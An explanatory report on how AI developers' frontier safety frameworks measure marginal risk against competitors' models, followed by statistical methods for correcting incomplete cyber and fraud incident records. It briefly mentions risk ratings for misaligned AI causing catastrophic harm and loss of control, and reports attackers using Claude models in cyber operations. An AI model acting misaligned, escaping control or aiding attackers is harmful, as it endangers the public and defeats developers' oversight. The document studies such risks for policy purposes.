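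An earlier version of Google's framework allowed it to adjust its security levels for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body. This condition relied on a weak part of the incident record, because a widely available model could meet it simply if nobody had traced any harm to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, that the September 2025 version instead compares Google's model with publicly available ones that have weaker security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, judges the new version an improvement but finds that it still depends on internal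 judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Meta's February 2025 framework makes the most demanding comparison, since a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test could let two companies with equally capable models both avoid the label, because the attack could go ahead with the other company's model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft compares its models with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

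### How much incident history the companies use

Nuclear engineers often start their risk estimates from past component failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI companies' estimates as more qualitative, and any numbers in them often come from experts rather than historical data.

Anthropic's policy cites no historical incident rates. The company's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons as "rare with limited casualties" but gives no rate. It cites Righetti's bioterrorism study for the claim that AI could materially raise the likelihood of such attacks. The report therefore uses the historical record indirectly, through a model whose most important inputs are judgements based on very few cases.

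Anthropic rates its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Readers can't tell whether this is closer to Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year or to a tenth of it. Verbal ratings also make gradual change hard to see. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned AI causes catastrophic harm from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change could reflect one large increase in risk or several small ones that together crossed a boundary.

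### How small increases accumulate

If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, ten models raise it by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would report ten increases of 5%. If its limit were 10% per model, none of these increases would reach it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

Releasing models in smaller steps makes such a limit easier to meet. A model that adds 20% would fail the 10% test, but the company could release the same improvement as two models that add about 9.5% each. It might do so just because it had started releasing models more often, without intending to avoid the rule.

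Anthropic's own tests show how this could happen. In a trial described in the February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use a Claude model without safeguards, while a control group had the internet but not Anthropic's models. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for people using Claude Opus 4. The right-hand column below divides each result by the one above it:

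| Model | Uplift over the control group | Uplift over the weaker model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.49 |

Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was an uplift of 2.8. If a later model improved on Opus 4 by 11%, the same as the difference between the two Sonnets, its uplift would be 2.81, which is above the threshold. Measured against a current-AI baseline that included Opus 4, its uplift would be only 1.11.

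The trial is too imprecise to settle such a close case. Opus 4's score has a margin of 13 points either way, and that range includes 70%, the score that corresponds to an uplift of 2.8. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections anyway because it could not rule out the need for them. The control group's baseline is also ambiguous. If some of its members used another company's chatbot, the trial compared Claude with current AI, and Claude's uplift over a world without AI would be higher than the table shows.

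Total risk would rise by 63% if attackers got the full benefit of every model and defences stayed the same. But if defenders used the same ten models to stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, total risk would end up about 2% below its starting level (1.63 × 0.6 ≈ 0.98). A company can tell whether risk is accumulating only if it also compares its models with a fixed baseline.

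### Why recent incidents can't supply a pre-AI baseline

Recent incident data already include the effects of AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Suppose that attackers who now use AI would have carried out a share s of all successful attacks without it, and that AI multiplies their successes by m. Then

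recorded attacks = pre-AI baseline × (1 + s × (m − 1)).

A record of 1,000 attacks fits very different baselines:

| Share using AI (s) | Multiplier (m) | Pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 800 |
| 80% | 2 | 556 |

To work back to the pre-AI baseline, an assessor has to know how much existing models help attackers, which is usually what the assessment is supposed to find out.

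An assessor who ignores this problem counts some of AI's help twice. In the middle row, the true number of attacks would rise from 1,000 to 1,200 if every attacker adopted AI with a multiplier of 1.5. An assessor who mistook the 1,000 for a pre-AI baseline would multiply it by 1.5 and predict 1,500. Assessors should therefore apply multipliers from trials with an AI-free control group to a pre-AI baseline. They should combine recent incident data with an estimate of what a new model adds to the AI that attackers were already using.

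Older data avoid this problem but reflect conditions that have since changed. Ransomware records from LockBit's peak predate the police action against the group, and fraud figures from before 2020 largely predate the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Most software was also easier to attack then. As a compromise, SaferAI used figures from the two or three years before its study.

### Where to draw the line

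No single cutoff date for a pre-AI baseline works for every kind of harm, because AI became useful for different tasks at different times. For phishing, the cutoff should probably be the end of 2022, when ChatGPT made fluent text available to anyone. For complex break-ins, including data up to 2024 is easier to defend, since AI was still weak at hacking then. A much later cutoff would be harder to justify, because in November 2025 Anthropic described an attack carried out through Claude Code. For laboratory work with viruses, even mid-2025 may be early enough, because the models of that time gave novices no clear help in finishing the core tasks.

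An early cutoff date gives a baseline with fewer incidents and older defences, while a later one includes more AI use. An assessor can calculate the baseline with two or three different dates and see how much the result changes. For American fraud, growth rates from 2020–22 and from 2023 gave estimates of AI's effect with opposite signs.

A current-AI baseline also needs to be limited to the capabilities attackers can use, which may not include those of the best existing model. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models in the cases it examined, which it attributes to their safeguards. It may have missed some, but a baseline that assumed every attacker had the full abilities of Mythos would still be too high, and would make the next model look less dangerous than it is.

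### Clauses that depend on competitors

With a current-AI baseline, a company can argue for weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similar model without safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

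OpenAI's clause is among the most detailed. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already done so. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra.

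In 2023 Anthropic reserved the option of loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The 2026 policy no longer contains that clause. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors in such AI have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. The new policy therefore still depends on what competitors do, but some of its conditions now push Anthropic towards more caution.

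Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can establish what these clauses require. The company would have to measure a rival's capabilities, which would be difficult given that Anthropic struggled to decide whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. It would also have to judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret, and it would have a commercial incentive to underrate them.

Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves total misuse unchanged only if every attacker the safeguards would have stopped goes to the rival's model and does equally well there. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90 attackers. If all 90 succeed with the rival's model, the safeguards don't reduce the number of successful attackers. If only 60 do, removing the safeguards adds 30 successful attackers. Williams and colleagues expect that some attackers won't know about the riskier model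 or will find it difficult to use, and that others could do more harm by combining two models. Incident records are little help in estimating how many blocked attackers would succeed elsewhere, because a company can't track people after it blocks them.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one in 10,000 conversations instead of one in 100,000, 100 million conversations produce 10,000 dangerous answers instead of 1,000. A rival's chatbot with the same error rate doesn't reduce that number. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing disaster, could double the probability, and that the models might also interact.

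They describe two ways standards could erode. One careless company could prompt the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival offers some defence, since two companies that both kept such a promise could not undercut each other in turn. But a third company without such a promise could still set a very low floor for both.

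### Arguments over marginal assessment

Few people object to asking how much risk AI adds. The California frontier policy report argues that comparing AI with earlier technology helps policymakers avoid blaming a model for harm that a search engine already made possible. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, as even Williams and colleagues accept. The dispute is mainly about whether the baseline should include other companies' AI.

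According to the Frontier Model Forum, a standard fixed in 2023 is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum adds that a fixed standard ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. This last objection applies to freezing the 2023 level of risk, but not to Anthropic's footnote, which freezes only the AI models.

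Anthropic makes the argument about competition more strongly. It says that if one developer paused to improve safety while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, and it cannot be tested with incident records.

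Some critics reject marginal risk as a justification for building dangerous systems, arguing that one laboratory's poor biosecurity does not excuse equally poor biosecurity at another. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one, so comparison there raises the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

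The arithmetic partly supports the critics. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one developer withdrew, it would fall to 61%, so each can truthfully claim to add only about four percentage points. These ten contributions add up to 39 points rather than 65 because each developer treats the risk from the other nine as fixed.

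Four points is the right figure for a single company deciding whether to withdraw, but a government that can regulate all ten companies should care about the 65%. Four points is also too low if the company's conduct affects its rivals. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks are avoidable if competitors would respond to stronger safeguards by strengthening their own. Competitor clauses make companies more likely to respond to each other's safeguards, at least when a rival weakens them.

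Reporting both numbers would answer much of the criticism. Anthropic's February report gives both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the same practice in the August edition (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Under the current policy, Anthropic has to explain its reasoning about competitors if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make the argument visible, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

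The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as the current industry-wide baseline and share enough information for others to check this. The commitment would keep standards from falling only if "current" referred to the baseline on a fixed date, because otherwise it would weaken whenever the industry's standards did.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code separates security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, from safety measures, such as preventing harmful answers. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let companies assess security risks relative to open models, but it is less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks.

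There is good reason to treat model theft and weakened safeguards differently. A thief gains very little by stealing a model no more capable than one anyone can download. But if a company weakens the safeguards on a chatbot with millions of users, the change affects all of them, including those who would never have downloaded an open model.

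## Ways to correct an incident catalogue or bound its errors

Companies need a catalogue of past incidents to build either kind of baseline, but catalogues have missing, late and outdated entries. A victim survey can help estimate how many events went unreported, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has never occurred. Ecologists, insurers and epidemiologists have developed other methods for records that contain at least some events.

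### Missing events and overlapping lists

Suppose the police have a list of 200 ransomware attacks in one year, insurers have a list of 150, and 30 attacks are on both. The police list contains 30 of the insurers' 150 attacks, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all attacks, there were 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. In general,

total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They tag the animals they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in software. In the ransomware example, the two lists contain 320 different attacks, so 680 are on neither.

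*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the assumptions for estimating a total from the overlap between two lists. Both lists must cover the same fixed set of events, every event must have the same chance of being recorded, an event's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other, and entries must be matched without error. Even if these assumptions hold, when only 30 attacks appear on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 700 to 1,300.

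The method underestimates the total when the same events are likely to reach both lists. Severe attacks, for example, are more likely to come to the attention of both the police and insurers. The same two lists could come from 1,750 attacks:

| | True attacks | Police list | Insurers' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Minor | 1,650 | 150 | 110 | 10 | 1,650 |
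| All | 1,750 | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |

Most attacks in the overlap are severe, which makes the police list look more complete than it is. Estimating severe and minor attacks separately would give the right total, but the assessor has to know that severity affects which attacks are listed and have the severity of each attack on record.

An assessor without that information can still calculate a range. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, use the odds ratio, which measures how much being on one list raises an event's odds of being on the other. With two lists,

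missing events = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) ÷ on both.

If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1, and the formula gives 170 × 120 ÷ 30 = 680 missing attacks. An assessor who believes the ratio is between 1 and 3 would get 680 to 2,040 missing attacks, or 1,000 to 2,360 attacks in total. The true ratio in the table is about 2.1, but an assessor can't calculate it from the two lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of missing attacks. The assessor has to base the range on knowledge of how the lists were made.

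The two American fraud databases, IC3 and the FTC's Consumer Sentinel, show how badly the method can fail. Many events are on both lists only because IC3 sends complaints to Sentinel. If every IC3 complaint were in Sentinel, the formula would return Sentinel's total, as if no fraud had gone unreported. The two main AI incident databases have a milder form of the same problem because both rely on news reports.

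Too little overlap is also a problem. In British data on victims of modern slavery, described in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019), two of the 15 possible pairs of lists had no cases in common, so the simple formula would divide by zero for those pairs. Matching errors can also shrink the overlap. If an assessor recognised only 20 of the 30 shared ransomware attacks, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

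No number of lists will reveal events that can't reach any of them, such as scams that the victims never notice.

### Late reports

The most recent months in a catalogue usually show too few incidents because many have not been reported yet. The hotel company Marriott, for example, suffered a major breach in 2014 that became public only in 2018. The usual correction is to divide each month's count by the share of incidents normally catalogued in the time since that month. If a catalogue lists 60 attacks from six months ago, and 40% of attacks normally appear within six months, the corrected count is 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150.

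Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, adjusted counts of American cyber incidents up to 2018 to include those not yet reported. A recent incident is in the data only if somebody reported it quickly, so averaging the recorded delays would make them look too short. They therefore used older incidents to estimate how common long delays were. The raw counts had been falling since 2016, but the corrected counts rose.

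Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found a similar reversal in breaches that companies had to report to eight American states. Raw counts suggested a decline after 2020, but the corrected counts increased. Companies reported at least 80% of breaches within a year and 90% within a year and a half.

The correction assumes that the assessor knows how long current delays are, but delays change. Sangari and Dallal divided incidents into those discovered almost at once and those discovered later. In the first group, the average delay was under 60 days until early 2016 but had risen to around 140 days in early 2018. They re-estimated the delays over a moving two-year window to allow for such changes. Even so, when they used the 2017 data to predict the counts a year later, the predictions for the most recent months were too low.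 Predictions from the 2018 data were generally too high.

AI could make old delay estimates wrong in either direction. If AI security tools raised the share of attacks that appear within six months to 60%, the 60 recorded attacks would represent 100, and the old correction would overstate the total by half. If attackers used AI to hide for longer, the old correction would understate the total.

The people who maintain a catalogue can measure reporting delays directly by saving dated copies of it. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) compares weekly copies of a database of armed conflict to find when each event first appeared. According to the paper, correcting for such delays requires a good understanding of what causes them.

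Correcting for reporting delays adds only events that will eventually be reported. Abraham and colleagues give an average delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. Correcting for that delay would raise the counts for recent months, but it would not add the many collisions that never make the news.

### The cost of favouring recent years

An assessor who thinks old incidents are a poor guide to the present can give them less weight. With a half-life of two years, an incident from two years ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from four years ago counts a quarter as much. This reduces the error from drift, but the estimate then relies on fewer incidents.

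Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted incidents that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

For a catalogue with 20 incidents a year for ten years, the result depends on the half-life:

| Half-life | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
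| None (equal weights) | 200 | ±14% |
| Five years | 173 | ±15% |
| Two years | 110 | ±19% |
| One year | 60 | ±25% |

Giving older incidents less weight leaves less data to estimate from. For common crimes such as fraud, this loss matters little compared with the likely error from using ten-year-old data. The method works much less well for rare events. Halving an incident's weight every two years would cut the estimated yearly rate of data-damaging worms from about 13% to just under 4%, only because the two attacks recorded since 2009 both happened in 2017.

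Down-weighting older incidents assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past more than the distant past, which is usually reasonable when change is gradual. But recent years also have the most incomplete reporting and the most AI use, so down-weighting gives the most weight to the data least suited to estimating a pre-AI baseline.

### Reweighting incidents to mimic a new threat

Assessors can also change the weights to represent a future that differs from the past. In 2026, a client asked Cyentia, a company that models cyber risk, how developments in AI such as Mythos might affect its estimates. Cyentia's *What if….?* illustrates the method with attacks that exploit software exposed to the internet. The company marked past incidents involving this technique and drew from them repeatedly at random, turning 1,000 records into 1,500, 2,000 or 10,000. It then ran its usual model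 on the altered data.

A tenfold increase in these incidents raised the estimated chance that a company would have an incident in the next year by at most 22%, for example from 15% to 18.3%. A doubling raised it by just under 4% in the same case. Doubling adds 1,000 records and a tenfold increase adds 9,000, so the larger increase would have raised the chance by 34% if each added record had the same effect. The effect of each added record therefore got smaller, although Cyentia points out that the total effect was more than five times that of doubling.

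Cyentia assumed the tenfold increase, and its data don't show whether the right figure is two or 50, so the modest result is not a forecast of what Mythos will do. A client can still use the calculation to see how much a given increase would matter.

Reweighting assumes that new attacks will differ from the copied ones only in number. If AI makes it profitable to attack small firms that criminals used to ignore, copying old attacks on large firms will only add more attacks on large firms to the catalogue. Copying also adds no new information, so ten copies of NotPetya would still provide only one estimate of what such a worm costs.

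Reweighting incident records cannot add a type of attack that is absent from them. For example, no weighting of earlier worms could have produced the University of Toronto's adaptive worm. To include it, an assessor would have to write a new scenario and estimate its probability and damage separately. Counterfactual loss analysis can help estimate the damage.

### Comparing attack types that AI helps more and less

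If AI helps with one type of attack much more than another, we can use the growth of the second type to estimate how much the first would have grown without AI. Economists call this difference in differences. Suppose recorded phishing attacks rise from 400 to 600 over two years, while thefts of company laptops rise from 300 to 360. Laptop thefts grew by 20%, so phishing would have reached 480 at the same rate. The estimated effect of AI is the remaining 120 attacks.

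Comparing growth in phishing with growth in laptop theft removes the effect of anything that raises both by the same percentage, such as a general increase in crime or in reporting. The comparison assumes that both would have grown at the same rate without AI. An assessor can check whether they grew at the same rate in earlier years, although that doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to.

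Changes in reporting rates can easily violate the assumption. In the survey behind *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), participants had reported 27% of data breaches, 46% of frauds and 52% of cases in which someone had gained access to their accounts. Underreporting doesn't bias the method if these rates stay constant, because the method compares growth rates. But if publicity about AI scams raised the reporting rate for fraud from 46% to 55%, recorded fraud would grow by about 20% even if the actual amount of fraud stayed the same.

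Attackers can also move between types, and AI may help with the supposedly unexposed type too. The table assumes complete reporting and starts with 400 attacks of the more exposed type and 300 of the less exposed type. Without AI, both would grow by 20%:

| | Without AI | AI leads 60 attackers to switch type | AI raises both types by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed type | 480 | 540 | 600 |
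| Less exposed type | 360 | 300 | 450 |
| Total | 840 | 840 | 1,050 |
| Estimated AI effect | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| True AI effect on the total | 0 | 0 | 210 |

In the middle column, 60 attackers switch from one type of attack to the other and make one attack each. The comparison counts them twice because they increase one type and reduce the other, which lowers the growth expected without AI. In the last column, the comparison finds no effect because AI helped both types equally.

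An assessor comparing two types of crime can reduce the risk that offenders switch between them by choosing types committed by different people. Few laptop thieves could easily take up phishing, but a ransomware affiliate can easily switch from using stolen passwords to exploiting software flaws. It is harder to choose two types of cybercrime where AI helps with only one, since a general-purpose model can help with almost any task done on a computer.

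### Bayesian networks

None of these corrections helps much when there are few relevant incidents and most of the knowledge is in experts' heads. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for such cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities in which each node represents a variable, such as whether AI wrote a message, and each link represents the influence of one variable on another.

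A very small network for phishing could have two nodes. Suppose AI writes 30% of the messages, and recipients fall for 5% of those but only 2% of the rest. The overall success rate is

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 2% = 2.9%.

The network can also estimate how often AI was involved in successes, even if no victim noticed it. AI wrote the message in 1.5 of every 2.9 successes, or 52%. But AI added only 31% of the successes, because the success rate would still have been 2% without it.

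To combine the expert's 5% with data, the assessor decides how many test messages the expert's opinion is worth. If it is worth 100, the 5% counts as five successes in 100 messages. If a trial then finds 12 successes in 400 messages, the combined estimate is 17 in 500, or 3.4%. Had the assessor valued the opinion at 1,000 messages, the estimate would be 4.4%. Without a trial, the estimate would be the expert's 5%, however elaborate the rest of the network.

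Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. They split AI's effect into parts that evaluators could measure and monitor separately, including more realistic messages, better targeting, more attacks and improved defences. They don't propose a specific risk threshold. Their examples of existing work include SaferAI's cyber models, whose ransomware baseline shows how much such a model can depend on judgement.

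The assumption most likely to cause errors is that the network includes all the important links. Suppose a spam filter and a trained employee each stop 90% of phishing messages. If they fail independently, 1% of messages get through, but if they both fail on the same well-written messages, 10% do. A network built from older data might omit this link between their failures, because clumsy wording used to give both a chance to catch the message. Fluent AI-written messages could defeat both at once, and the network would then underestimate the number that get through by a factor of ten.

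### New reporting laws

Governments can improve a catalogue by requiring organisations to report incidents. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but most of its requirements have not yet taken effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

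Under the rule, companies in sectors such as energy and health care would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, the proposed version would cover 316,244 organisations.

The European Union's NIS2 directive already imposes a broad reporting duty. Organisations must send a first report of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a more detailed one later (*From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, 2025).

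Both laws cover cyber incidents whether or not AI was involved. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and creates a hotline for the public. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. The EU's duty, under the AI Act, had not yet taken effect.

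A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee a complete record. Britain still uses rules based on the directive that came before NIS2. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to collect the reports made under those rules in 2024. They found 30 cyber incidents, none in the energy sector, while the National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 89 significant incidents in the year to August 2024.

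The counts of 30 and 89 cover different periods and organisations, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate. The British rules also require a report only when an incident seriously disrupts an essential service, so a spy who only copies files may never trigger that duty. All five reportable cyberattacks on health care in England were ransomware, while 36% of the attacks in the CISA notices that Ali and Hicks examined involved espionage. An assessor who treated the mandatory record as complete could conclude that espionage was rare.

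When a new reporting duty does increase reporting, the counts from before and after it are no longer comparable. Avanzi and colleagues report that notifications of data breaches in Australia rose by 712% in the first year of a mandatory scheme compared with the last year of the voluntary one. That rise is too large to mistake for a real increase in breaches, but a smaller one could easily be mistaken for one. If CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect in 2027, recorded attacks on American infrastructure will probably rise just as attackers gain access to better AI.

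Avanzi and colleagues dealt with this problem by excluding breaches from before each state's reporting duty began. This makes the remaining years comparable but shortens the record, and for a new law it would leave no pre-AI years. They also compared only breaches of similar size, because states set different reporting thresholds. Washington requires reports only for breaches that affect more than 500 residents, while Indiana requires them for all breaches. As a result, breaches above that size make up 90% of Washington's published list but only 7% of Indiana's.

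It is better to keep the old catalogue running alongside the new one for at least a year. Suppose a voluntary list has 100 entries in the year before reporting becomes mandatory. In the year after, it has 110 and the new mandatory list has 812. The voluntary list suggests growth of 10%, and the assessor can link the two series by dividing mandatory counts by 7.4 (812 ÷ 110). This works only if organisations keep using the voluntary list as before, and many may stop once they have to report elsewhere.

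Smaller administrative changes can also make a series inconsistent over time. In November 2026, CISA introduced a form that asks in more detail whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. If reports of social engineering then increase, the cause could be AI-written messages or the new form.

### How wrong the reporting rate would have to be

After these corrections, the reporting rate will often still be uncertain. An assessor can then work out which reporting rate would change a given decision.

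Suppose a catalogue records 120 attacks a year, and the assessor thinks it captures 40% of all attacks, so the true number would be 300. Each attack costs $250,000 on average, so the baseline harm is $75 million a year. A new AI model would increase the number of attacks by 20%, adding $15 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would prevent half of the added harm, or $7.5 million, so it is worth buying.

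With a reporting rate r, the safeguard's benefit is

(120 ÷ r) × $250,000 × 0.20 × 0.5 = $3 million ÷ r.

This equals the cost of $5 million when r is 60%, so the decision changes only if the true reporting rate is more than one and a half times the assessor's estimate. The rates for the three types of incident in the Canadian survey ranged from 27% to 52%. If the true rate is in that range, the safeguard is worth its cost, and the assessor doesn't need a better estimate.

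The break-even rate also depends on the uplift:

| Increase in attacks due to AI | Safeguard is worth buying if the reporting rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 40% | Any rate |

If AI adds only 10% more attacks, the assessor's 40% reporting rate is above the break-even rate, and the safeguard costs more than it saves. So a modest error in the uplift estimate could change the decision even if the reporting rate were correct.

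The calculation so far also assumes that unreported attacks cost as much as reported ones, but victims are probably more likely to report large losses. If the 180 unreported attacks cost only $50,000 each, the baseline harm falls from $75 million to $39 million and the safeguard's benefit falls to $3.9 million, which is less than its cost. The safeguard would then be justified only if the reporting rate were below 23%. Every rate between 27% and 52% now leads to the opposite decision from before, so the assessor would learn more from finding out what unreported attacks cost than from counting them more accurately.
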